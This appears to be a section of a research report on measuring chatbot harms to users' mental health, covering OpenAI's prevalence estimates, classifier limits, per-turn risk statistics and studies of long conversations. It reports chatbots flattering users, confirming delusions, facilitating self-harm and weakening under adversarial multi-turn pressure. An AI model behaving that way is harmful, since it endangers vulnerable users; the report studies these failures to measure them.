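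OpenAI also didn't say how much of a conversation the classifiers it used for the October disclosure could process. In their general study, Chatterji and colleagues gave their classifiers each sampled message plus the ten before it, or about five turns counting both sides, and cut every message at 5,000 characters. That is enough context to identify a simple request, such as one for a recipe, but a suicide classifier with the same limits would process turn 80 without anything the user wrote before about turn 75.

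The same study excluded users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of having their chats used for training, and conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI did not describe the sample behind its October estimates, so we can't tell whether they have the same exclusions. If they do, they omit 16-year-olds who gave their real age and conversations about suicide that users deleted so nobody at home would find them.

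OpenAI gave no error bars for its estimates. Sampling error may be fairly small. In a random sample of a million users with a true flagged share of 0.07 percent, the measured share would usually fall between 0.065 and 0.075 percent. An error bar that covered only sampling error would be misleadingly narrow, because the uncertainty about the classifier is much larger. The clinicians rated smaller samples, including 677 replies on psychosis, mania and related signs. If each model produced half of those replies and the clinicians disliked half of GPT-4o's, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 39 percent fall in disliked replies would be very roughly 26 to 50 percent.

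OpenAI published nothing about what happened to the users afterward. We don't know how many of the 1.2 million people who wrote about suicidal plans called a helpline, felt better the next morning or harmed themselves. The percentages also can't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people are distressed for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Platformer cites a National Alliance on Mental Illness estimate that 12.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 25 seriously considered suicide in 2024. That is far above OpenAI's 0.15 percent, but it covers a whole year and a single age group, and it includes people who never told anyone.

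Some clinicians think that OpenAI's figures understate the danger. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a *New York Times* investigation in which mental health professionals said that 5 to 15 percent of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. This is compatible with OpenAI's 0.07 percent, because a person can be vulnerable for years without writing anything that a classifier would flag in a given week. OpenAI's figure is a guide to how many people already show signs of a crisis, so the 5 to 15 percent is more useful for estimating how many might come to harm if a chatbot keeps agreeing with them.

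### Adler's demand for proof

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021 and left the company in 2024, responded in *The New York Times* the day after the estimates appeared. Two weeks earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had said that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler doubted that the problems were fixed and wrote "Prove it", as quoted by Tangermann in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*. He called the estimates a "great first step" but criticised OpenAI for leaving out the rates from previous months.

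In the version of his essay that DT Next published as *Moral hazard*, Adler asks for regular reports, perhaps every quarter, and points out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data this way. In an earlier post, quoted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, he warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. A regular schedule would help with this problem because companies couldn't wait for a good quarter to report.

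Adler's point about earlier months is strong. OpenAI reported that bad replies had become less common, but we can't infer from this whether fewer people were in trouble. If ChatGPT's replies in August were making some users' delusions worse, better replies should eventually reduce the share of users who show signs of delusion, but we can't test this with a single estimate from October.

OpenAI's caution is also partly justified. When an event is this rare, a small change in method can affect the measured rate more than a real change in users would. If OpenAI had used a broader definition of psychosis in October than in June, the rate would have appeared to rise even if users had not changed. But a company can avoid this problem by applying the same classifier to both periods, if it still has the older conversations or labels. OpenAI had already done something similar by later running its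 new tests on the August model.

OpenAI must also have measured the August model's replies in live traffic to calculate a 65 percent fall. That suggests it had found sensitive conversations from August and might have been able to publish their prevalence. But it may instead have run both models during the same weeks in autumn, which would have given it comparable replies but no earlier prevalence rate. Either way, it could at least have published the classifier's error rates, which don't depend on historical data.

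### Have newer figures appeared?

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates of the share of users or messages that show these signs. The closest thing to an update is in the system card for GPT-5.1, a safety report released with the model in November 2025. In it, OpenAI reported early "online measurements" of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, taken from live use. OpenAI explained that these can show how common a risk is and whether users' behaviour is shifting. Its offline tests, by contrast, are closer to a worst case, and typically use very long conversations into which it has inserted bad replies from older models.

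Later announcements have mostly concerned safeguards and tests. OpenAI's February 2026 update has no new prevalence rates. According to a Reuters article in The Straits Times, the company's October 2026 report on teenagers covered time spent and responses to break reminders. The article doesn't mention any new prevalence rates either.

The newest figures don't update the October 2025 disclosure. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 percent of replies in long conversations about self-harm, up from 86 percent for an earlier model. Those conversations were simulated, so the figures don't show how often real users have such conversations or how often ChatGPT fails them. OpenAI likewise cautions that the mental health and self-harm test scores for GPT-Live-1, a voice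 model it released in 2026, are not a guide to safety across all live traffic.

Journalists have therefore kept using the old percentages. In August 2026, Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* applied the 0.15 percent from October 2025 to 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week with suicidal plans or intent. The increase from 1.2 million comes entirely from the growth in users. The new figure is valid only if the share stayed the same while OpenAI replaced its models and added safeguards over the year, and nobody outside the company can check this. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, published in June 2026, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blamed the companies' deliberate opacity for much of what the public and clinicians still don't know.

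## How can risk be measured turn by turn?

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and a developer counts a conversation as flagged if any message in it is flagged. A harmless conversation of *n* messages then has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of a false flag, which is 0.3 percent for 3 messages and 18 percent for 200. If the developer plotted the share of flagged conversations against length, risk would appear to rise sixtyfold between those lengths even if every conversation was harmless.

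This assumes that the errors are independent, but in practice they cluster. A novelist working on a murder scene may set off the same false alarm forty times in one thread, but they produce only one flagged conversation. Clustering lowers the 18 percent figure, but long conversations are still falsely flagged more often than short ones.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the OpenAI and MIT researchers warn of this bias in a footnote and describe a correction in an appendix. They replace the yes-or-no flag with a score between 0 and 1, the chance that *K* messages drawn at random from the conversation would include at least one flagged message. If *m* of the conversation's *N* messages have flags, the score is

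1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) ÷ C(*N*, *K*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Conversations with fewer than *K* messages keep the ordinary flag.

With *K* = 10, a 200-message conversation scores 0.05 if one message is flagged and 0.66 if twenty are. If errors are independent, harmless conversations of ten or more messages score 0.01 on average whatever their length, so the bias disappears. But a 200-message conversation with one real message about a suicide plan also scores only 0.05. The correction therefore works better for habits, such as a chatbot's use of pet names, than for emergencies, where a single message matters.

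When the researchers applied the correction to data from their trial, the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat relative to other users', but the overall pattern stayed similar. They reported uncorrected scores unless they said otherwise. The correction needs a label for every message, but their labels for live ChatGPT traffic apply to whole conversations.

People can check a classifier's emergency flags by hand. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Two of the researchers read every message their classifier had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 suicide flags and 82 of 133 violence flags. Checking removes false alarms however long the conversation is, but it can't recover messages the classifier missed, and someone has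 to read very private text.

### Per-turn risk

Per-turn risk is the chance that an event, such as an unsafe reply, occurs at a given turn, among conversations that reach that turn without it. The idea comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines last. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied it to nine language models in *Time-To-Inconsistency*. When a model's first answer to a factual question was correct, they pushed back up to eight times and recorded the turn of its first wrong answer.

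If *T* is the turn of the first event, the per-turn risk *h* and the share *S* of conversations still free of the event after turn *t* are

*h*(*t*) = Pr(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*)

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

Figures from *TAF-MED* (2026) show how this differs from counting unsafe replies. In each of the test's 4,000 conversations, a user says they intend to self-treat and asks two follow-up questions, and an automated judge grades all three replies.

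| Turn | Unsafe replies, as a share of all replies | Conversations with only safe replies or near-misses so far | First unsafe reply | Per-turn risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 4,000 | 1,054 | 26.4% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 2,915 | 1,565 | 53.7% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 1,350 | 224 | 16.6% |

(From turn 2, the table leaves out 31 conversations whose first reply the judge rated as neither safe nor unsafe.)

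At turn 3, more than half of the replies were unsafe, but only about one in ten of those was the first unsafe reply in its conversation. Most conversations that had an unsafe reply had their first by turn 2. The formula for *S* gives 0.736 × 0.463 × 0.834, or about 0.284, so 28.4 percent of conversations never had an unsafe reply, which matches the 71.6 percent that had at least one. The share of unsafe replies is a better measure of how much bad advice users receive, while the per-turn risk better shows when it starts.

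Measuring every turn also shows whether a decline is gradual or sudden. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) studies models that generate ideas under constraints set by the user. A judge scored each turn from a transcript cut off after that turn, so later text couldn't affect the score. When the user applied pressure, the share of runs in which Gemini Flash-Lite broke constraints it could still recall rose from 42.1 percent at turn 1 to 78.9 percent at turn 2 and 86.8 percent at turn 5. Over four fifths of the increase came between turns 1 and 2, but a researcher who tested only turns 1 and 5 might have described a steady decline.

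Li and colleagues also used per-turn risk to predict failures in saved conversations. Their program raised an alert when the estimated chance of failure within the next two turns passed a threshold. It raised an alert before the failure in 76 percent of the conversations that failed, and raised a false alert in 19 percent of those that didn't. In their test set, 88 of 140 conversations failed, so nearly nine in ten of the conversations with alerts were ones that failed. If only one conversation in a thousand failed, a program with the same error rates would flag about 250 conversations for each failure it caught.

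### An ended conversation is not a safe outcome

Real users leave when they like, so the analyst has to decide how to handle conversations that stop early. A test can avoid this problem by running every conversation to the same length.

Suppose a developer follows 1,000 conversations, and 8 have an unsafe reply within the first ten turns. Of the other 992, 792 end at turn 10 and 200 continue to turn 50. Ten of those 200 have their first unsafe reply after turn 10. Counting the 792 shorter conversations as safe through turn 50 gives a risk of 18 in 1,000, or 1.8 percent. But those conversations provide no evidence about the risk in turns 11 to 50, because they ended before reaching them.

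The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which at each step divides the number of events by the number of conversations still running. Here the risk is 0.8 percent in the first ten turns and 5 percent in the next forty, so the chance of an unsafe reply by turn 50 is 1 − 0.992 × 0.95, or 5.8 percent. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses this estimator for test dialogues of up to ten turns. It treats dialogues still safe at the end as "right-censored", meaning that their later outcomes are unknown.

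The 5.8 percent figure is right only if the 792 conversations that ended would have had the same risk, had they continued, as the 200 that did. If they would have had no risk, the figure falls back to 1.8 percent, and if they would have had twice the risk, it rises to 9.7 percent. An analyst can't tell from the conversations alone which assumption is closest to the truth, but can publish the range.

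People also leave for different reasons. One person has found the recipe she wanted, another was hurt by a reply that the classifier missed, and a third has moved to a new thread to continue an argument. One of the 19 people whose chats Moore and colleagues studied died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. If the classifier had flagged none of the replies, a survival analysis would treat that conversation as one that just stopped. A developer can reduce this problem by following the account into later threads, but it seldom learns what happened to someone who never came back.

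### How a change in who remains can imitate decay

In a hypothetical chatbot, 90 percent of users have a 0.0001 chance of getting an unsafe reply at each turn and leave after turn 5. The other 10 percent have a 0.01 chance at each turn and stay to turn 50.

| Turns | Who is present | Average risk per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 90% low-risk, 10% high-risk | 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109 |
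| 6 to 50 | High-risk only | 0.01 |

The average risk rises about ninefold after turn 5, although no individual's risk has changed. On a chart, it would look as if the safeguards failed at turn 6. Something similar probably happens in live traffic, because people with a quick question leave early and people in trouble may have more reason to stay.

To check whether risk appears to rise only because some conversations end earlier than others, the developer can take just the conversations that reached turn 50 and plot their risk from turn 1. In the example, that line is flat at 1 percent. If the line rises instead, the change in which conversations remain can't be the reason. The check doesn't cover conversations that ended sooner, some of which may have ended because they went badly.

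The same effect can also make a chatbot appear to improve. Suppose half of all conversations have a 20 percent risk per turn and the other half 1 percent, and each leaves the count after its first unsafe reply. The average risk is 10.5 percent at turn 1 but only 3.4 percent at turn 10, because most of the high-risk conversations have already left the count.

This may explain a surprising result in Li and colleagues' study. They measured how far the meaning of the user's prompts moved from turn to turn, and found that a sudden jump made a wrong answer much more likely, while a large total movement since the start made one less likely. They concluded that models adapt to a shifting conversation. But only conversations that last can build up a large total, so those with large totals would tend to be less prone to failure anyway. Li and colleagues point out that two kinds of statistical model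 gave the same result, but this is weak support because both used the same surviving conversations. They also report that the quarter of conversations with the most total movement failed after a median of 4.2 rounds, sooner than the rest, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

### Distress, unsafe replies and weakening safeguards

A rise in unsafe replies can have more than one cause, even when the same people are present at every turn. The table shows an invented chatbot that gives unsafe replies only after messages that show distress.

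| | Turns 1 to 10 | After turn 50, if users are more distressed | After turn 50, if safeguards are weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages showing distress | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Unsafe replies to those messages | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Unsafe replies, as a share of all replies | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The bottom row quadruples in both cases. Only the middle row, the rate of unsafe replies given equal distress, shows whether the safeguards have weakened. If a developer publishes only the bottom row, readers cannot tell whether the safeguards weakened or users became more distressed.

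Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tried to separate risk in the user's messages from risk in the chatbot's replies. A language model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request, and a classifier labelled the messages from both sides. The conversations ran to 101 messages after the opening prompt, or 51 turns. Later in the conversations, the share of user messages labelled safe generally rose while the share of safe replies kept falling, so openly harmful wording in the latest message doesn't explain the decline. But Salmani and Lewis concede that a message can look harmless and still pursue the same goal. They also stress that they did not isolate the effect of length, because the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier replies all changed together.

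In real chats, the natural approach is to look only at replies to distressed messages. Moore and colleagues did this for the 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and found that the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent of cases. That is about seven cases, too few to divide into early and late turns. Comparing early and late replies also requires a measure of severity, because a classifier may flag both "I feel a bit hopeless" and a goodbye note. If goodbye notes tend to come later, replies to flagged messages could get worse without any change in the safeguards.

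### Designs that come closer to cause

Four kinds of comparison can help to show whether length itself makes replies less safe.

| Design | What it compares | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Within one conversation | Replies to early and late distress in the same thread | Labels, severity and position for every turn |
| Matching on early turns | Conversations that began alike but then took different courses | Early text or labels, model version, and later turns from the same account |
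| Replay | New replies to the same last message after a short and a long history | Full text of conversations and access to the model |
| Randomised change | Users or conversations that the developer assigns by chance to different versions | Control of the product, and outcomes for everyone assigned |

Comparing early and late replies within one conversation controls for everything about the user that stays fixed, such as age or illness. Suppose 1,000 conversations each contain two equally severe messages, one before turn 10 and one after turn 50. The chatbot answers both safely in 900 conversations and both unsafely in 20. Only the early reply is unsafe in another 20, and only the late one in the remaining 60. So the late reply is the unsafe one in 60 of the 80 conversations where the two differ, when we'd expect about 40 if position made no difference. This is good evidence that late replies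 are worse, but not that length is the reason, because something else may have changed by then. For example, the user may have told the chatbot that his messages were lines from a play.

The direction of cause can also be unclear. Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. They note that such messages could promote heavy use or result from it. Their calculation controlled for the message's relative position. If that means the fraction of the conversation already past, the result shows little more than that romantic messages occur in longer conversations. A message halfway through a 20-message chat has 10 messages left after it, and one halfway through a 200-message chat has 100, regardless of its content.

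**Matching on early turns.** Suppose two women describe similar breakups with similar distress in their first ten turns. One stays in the same thread for sixty turns, while the other opens a new thread after thirty and writes thirty more turns there. If the chatbot handles the first woman's last messages worse than the second woman's, thread length is a plausible cause, since both have written the same number of turns.

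Matching works only as well as high-risk users can be identified from their early turns, and imperfect matching can exaggerate the apparent rise in risk. In the example with 90 percent low-risk users, suppose that matching correctly identifies eight of every ten high-risk users and places the other two in the low-risk group. That group's average risk is about 0.0003 until turn 5. After that, only the misplaced users remain, and their risk is 0.01. The group's risk therefore appears to rise about thirtyfold, more than three times the apparent rise without any matching.

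In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot's first reply helped predict whether its later replies would break the same rule. Their benchmark tests rules against behaviour such as flattery or claiming to have feelings. They continued 270 conversations for three more turns with a simulated user. When the first reply broke a given rule, later replies broke it at a steady rate of about 68 percent. When the first reply did not break the rule, the rate was 25.6 percent at turn 2 and 31.5 percent at turn 4. The simulated users could not leave, so the rise in the second group is not due to a change in who remained. An average across all the conversations would have hidden the difference between the two groups.

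OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a way to compare models on the same conversation history. The researchers took conversations from live use, removed identifying details, and had a new model replace the old model's reply while the earlier text stayed fixed. To study length with a similar method, a developer would instead give one model the same final message after different histories.

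Huang and colleagues replayed 229 conversations from WildChat, one of the public collections described earlier, up to each user message. All 16 models they tested saw the same history, so the comparison is fair. But the earlier replies came from ChatGPT, so the test can't show how a model's own replies would have steered the conversation. For example, a model that would have calmed the user at turn 2 must still answer the turn 5 message that ChatGPT's replies led to. The researchers also counted a rule as broken if any reply broke it, which they note partly explains why the rates were higher than for opening messages alone.

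A short history differs from a long one in content as well as length, so a careful replay needs a third version that replaces the long history with the same amount of unrelated text. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) compared model replies with and without context from two weeks of real chats by 38 people. Models tended to agree with the user more when they had the context. Some did so even when the context was synthetic and unrelated to the user, which suggests that extra text can have an effect of its own.

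*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) instead compares conversations of equal length but different content. In one version, the user makes small talk, discloses something deeply personal, and then returns to small talk for four turns. In the other, the user makes small talk throughout. Right after the disclosure, the two versions differed on 38 combinations of model and behaviour. Thirty of these differences were still detectable four turns later, though the median effect had shrunk to 58 percent of its original size. What a user said earlier can therefore affect a model's behaviour for several turns, regardless of the turn number.

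Cutting the history can also remove the earlier signs of distress that make an ordinary-looking message alarming. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) avoids this problem by giving models the same five signs of distress either in one message or spread across an otherwise identical conversation. Four of the six models met the standard set by experienced support workers in 26 to 59 percent of cases when the signs came in one message, but in only 3 to 6 percent when they were spread out. Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to comparing replies to the same level of distress. It measures the effect of spreading the signs out, though, and models might respond better to a long conversation that ends with one unmistakable message.

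The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment in which a developer randomises a change to its chatbot. For example, whenever a conversation reached turn 30, the software could randomly decide whether to repeat the safety instructions to the model. The conversations with and without the repeated instructions would be alike on average at turn 30, including in ways that nobody recorded. If the repeated instructions made later replies safer, that would show that something fixable goes wrong in long conversations.

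The developer must then count outcomes for everyone in each group. If the change causes some distressed people to leave at turn 35, a comparison of only those who reach turn 60 is again biased by who stayed. A change that moves people into a new thread also automatically shortens conversations, so the developer has to track outcomes by person rather than by conversation.

Rare events require very large trials. The developer needs about 47,000 conversations in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in an event's rate from 0.1 to 0.05 percent of conversations. If one conversation in a thousand is long enough to qualify, the developer has to draw on 94 million conversations to fill both groups. OpenAI has enough traffic for this, but a university does not.

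Smaller trials can answer other questions. The OpenAI and MIT researchers randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. But participants chose how long to chat beyond a short daily task, so the trial's comparisons between heavy and light users aren't randomized. Some services already assign people at random. Crisis Text Line, which supports people in crisis by text message, randomly assigns them to counsellors. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) explains that differences between counsellors' results therefore don't come from counsellors choosing whom to help. A chatbot developer that releases a new model to a random tenth of its users can make a similar comparison between models.

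It would be wrong to keep people in crisis chatting for longer just to see what happens, but a developer can ethically randomise an added protection. Researchers can use simulated users to study the effect of longer chats. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) built its simulated users from chat histories donated by volunteers and placed the crises in synthetic conversations.

### When the classifier has trouble with long text

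All of these designs rely on labels, and recall may fall in late turns. If 1 percent of messages show distress at every turn, but recall falls from 90 percent at turn 5 to 60 percent at turn 80, the flagged share falls from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, and distress appears to decline by a third even though its true rate is constant. Labels can also overstate risk in late turns. Salmani and Lewis note that a judge that processes the whole conversation may be influenced by its increasingly hostile tone, and could then rate a borderline late reply more harshly than an identical early one.

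One response is to give the classifier less text. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of child safety on the gaming platform, split chat logs into pieces of 50 lines, partly because language models tend to make poor use of information in the middle of long inputs. Moore and colleagues gave their classifier each message with only the three before it. The task is then about equally hard at turn 5 and turn 80, which makes comparing them fairer. But a short piece or window can leave out earlier messages needed to understand a late one, as with the ten-message limit in OpenAI's general usage study.

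A developer can measure how a classifier's detection rate changes over a conversation by planting the same known message at different turns in real conversations and seeing how often the classifier flags it. If it catches 90 of 100 at turn 5 and 60 of 100 at turn 80, the developer can correct the counts of flagged messages for that difference. Messages that are alarming only in context are harder to test. Human reviewers need to read the whole conversation and label samples of both flagged and unflagged messages from each range of turns.

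### Risk spread over separate conversations

Counting turns within a thread treats each new thread as a fresh start, which is wrong for a user who opens a new thread every evening to continue the same subject.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) links 187,093 conversations to the 766 people who had them. Among people who scored 10 or more on a standard depression questionnaire, an average of 5.7 percent of conversations concerned mental health, compared with 3.1 percent for the others. This is a difference in how often people discuss mental health across their whole history, so a classifier that processes one conversation at a time cannot detect it.

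A new thread may not be a fresh start for the model either, because many chatbots now keep a memory of the user and add it to later conversations. With memory switched on, a reply at turn 1 may already reflect months of chat. Of the kinds of context that Jain and Park tested, these memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including a 45 percent increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

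Risk also builds up across conversations. *TRACE* (2026) applies the general probability rule that the chance of at least one unsafe reply is at most the sum of the chances at each turn. At a risk of 0.01 percent per turn, someone with 3,000 turns in a year has at most a 30 percent chance of getting an unsafe reply, and the chance is 26 percent if the turns are independent. These figures are the same whether the turns form ten conversations of 300 turns or a thousand of 3. But the risk per conversation is about 3 percent for the long conversations and 0.03 percent for the short ones, so a developer that publishes only the rate per conversation would make the person with short conversations look a hundred times safer.

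To avoid this, a developer needs a second count that runs across threads, such as the person's total turns in the past week or month. That requires linking conversations by account. The OpenAI and MIT researchers linked them with internal user identifiers and kept only the classifier's labels for the study, not the chat text.

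## What have studies of real use found about long conversations and heavy users?

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* linked conversations by account to check whether the people who use ChatGPT most also show the most emotional signs. From late 2024, the OpenAI and MIT researchers compared two groups who used Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud. "Power users" ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day of the study, and they stayed in that group until the end. The control group was a random sample of people who used the feature. The researchers ran their classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and compared how often each group's conversations showed each sign.

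Power users' conversations generally showed the signs more often. For some signs, such as the chatbot's use of a pet name, the rate was more than twice as high. The gap may arise partly because power users' conversations are longer and so more likely to be flagged. Having more conversations wouldn't by itself raise the rates, because they are shares of conversations.

Power users also differed greatly from one another. The researchers looked more closely at about 6,000 who held more than 80 percent of their conversations in English. For most signs, most of these people triggered the classifier in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations. Only the top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few individuals did so in more than half of their conversations. Heavy use alone is a poor guide to who is emotionally involved with a chatbot, because a power user may simply be spending hours practising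 spoken Spanish.

The researchers also followed power users for up to three months. For each user with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that showed a given sign. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group of users had rising lines. The downward slopes may be partly because people entered the power-user group on one of their busiest days. If a man talked to ChatGPT all evening because his girlfriend had just left him, his later conversations would probably be calmer whatever the chatbot did. A straight line can also miss a two-week crisis in the middle of the period.

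A survey gave some support to the classifiers' labels. Among roughly 400 respondents who spoke mostly English to ChatGPT, those who considered it a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often.

### The 28-day trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full the 28-day trial that the same two teams ran to learn whether chatbot use changes people. The teams recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being without it) and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences).

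By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. The association was strongest for dependence. When the researchers divided participants into tenths by total time, the heaviest users showed a clear fall in socialising and clear rises in dependence and problematic use.

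The researchers assigned the version and the topic but not the time, so these associations don't show that more time with the chatbot caused the outcomes. Suppose a woman's partner leaves her in the second week. She becomes lonelier, sees fewer friends and talks to ChatGPT for half an hour every night. Her data would fit the pattern even if the chatbot had no effect on her, and adjusting for her loneliness on the first day wouldn't help, because the breakup came later. The adjustment is even weaker for dependence and problematic use, which the researchers first measured after a week of chatting. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the average fall in loneliness might be due to the season or the holidays.

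Participants randomly assigned to the engaging voice talked longer, averaging 6.16 minutes a day against 4.35 for text. Yet when Fang and colleagues adjusted for time, the engaging-voice group was less lonely and less dependent than the text group, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a more humanlike chatbot must create more dependence. But adjusting for time may mean comparing different kinds of people, since someone who spends ten minutes a day with a text chatbot may be keener on it than someone who spends ten minutes with an engaging voice.

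Even the trial's heavy users spent little time with the chatbot compared with the people in the cases that have reached court. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, with a maximum of 27.65, while the Raine family's lawyers allege an average of 3.7 hours a day, eight times that maximum. Participants had 31,857 conversations and exchanged a little over 300,000 messages, or nine to ten messages per conversation. If that total includes the chatbot's replies, the average conversation had about five turns. The trial is therefore evidence about minutes of use per day over a month, but provides little evidence about what happens late in a long conversation, such as at turn 80.

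### Does the user's mood change during a conversation?

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) studied changes within single conversations. Researchers randomly sampled about 4.5 million conversations from Free and Pro accounts over thirteen days in April 2025. They kept the 131,484 (2.9 percent) in which people sought things like relationship advice, coaching, counselling or companionship, or engaged in romantic or sexual role-play.

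Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports how users' tone changed in conversations with at least six user messages, excluding role-play. A classifier rated the first three and last three user messages on a five-point scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). On average, people sounded slightly more positive at the end. An average could hide a minority who got much worse, but the appendix also gives the full distribution. The most common result was no change, improvements outweighed declines, and large swings in either direction were uncommon.

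The improvement may partly reflect how people talk. Someone with a problem describes it first, and Anthropic acknowledges that this alone may make later messages sound more neutral. Many people also say thank you before they leave.

A more serious limitation is that the classifier is instructed to ignore the subject and rate only the feeling expressed. In the instructions, which the appendix reproduces, a person who feels "such peace thinking about death" is an example of a positive rating. A user who grows calm because he has decided to die would therefore count as improving, as would one who is overjoyed because he believes he is a prophet. Anthropic's study didn't cover extreme patterns of use or the reinforcement of delusions, so its finding that conversations showed no clear negative spirals doesn't extend to those cases.

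Comparing only the start and end of a conversation also works less well as the conversation gets longer. The first three and last three user messages are all of the user's messages when there are six, but only 3 percent when there are 200, so the comparison would miss a crisis at message 120 if the user had recovered by the end.

For conversations with more than 50 user messages, Anthropic described only the topics people discussed, such as trauma, conflicts at work and whether AI is conscious. It also noticed that longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, but did not say how often. Longer conversations have more turns in which the subject can change, so Anthropic would need to measure the rate of this change per turn to show that length encourages companionship.

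The sample contained at most 1.15 conversations per user in any category, so a few very active people can't have produced the results. But with so few conversations per person, the researchers couldn't follow anyone from week to week, which Anthropic says made emotional dependence hard to study.

### Severe cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for some harms that the earlier study had left out. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

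The most common severe form was reality distortion, such as Claude confirming a delusion, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. In 0.048 percent, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent, there were signs that they had acted in a way that didn't reflect their values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. These last two rates are probably too low, since few people return to a chat to report that its advice went wrong.

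The 0.076 percent is a share of conversations, while OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania is a share of people. The two figures are also based on different signs, so their similarity is a coincidence.

The severity ratings are also less certain than the validation suggests. The classifier came within one level of the human rating more than 95 percent of the time, but on a scale with only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A classifier that rated every moderate conversation as severe would still pass this test, and the severe rate would be far too high.

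Sharma and colleagues give no rates by conversation length in their main results and mention length only in summaries of groups of similar conversations. In one group, Claude validated stories of persecution over roughly 30 to 50 or more exchanges (an exchange is about one turn). In another, users consulted Claude compulsively over 40 to more than 300 exchanges. Most chatbot conversations are far shorter, so the severe cases seem to be unusually long.

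How much riskier this makes long conversations depends on how common they are. Suppose half of the conversations with severe reality distortion run past 30 turns:

| Share of all conversations past 30 turns | Risk in long conversations | Risk in shorter ones | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9% | 0.04% | 49 |
| 10% | 0.38% | 0.04% | 9 |

Anthropic could supply the real numbers from the turn counts that Clio keeps, but part of the link between conversation length and severity would still come from the definitions. A case counts as severe only if the user "systematically" hands over moral judgements or hands over many decisions, which is hardly possible in two turns. Reality distortion is a better test of the link, because Claude can confirm a delusion in a single reply.

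There is some evidence that reality distortion gets worse as a conversation goes on. The researchers found an escalating pattern in most conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion, whereas the other two forms were mostly stable. But they didn't score the conversations turn by turn. Instead, a language model coded 132 summaries, each describing a group of conversations, with 7,200 conversations in total. The researchers weighted each summary by the size of its group, so if a summary described escalation, every conversation in the group counted as escalating. They also caution that such summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

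A second dataset contains more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users had acted against their own values. This difference may arise because people can regret a message they sent but have no reason to complain about a falsehood they still believe.

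### Chat logs from people who report harm

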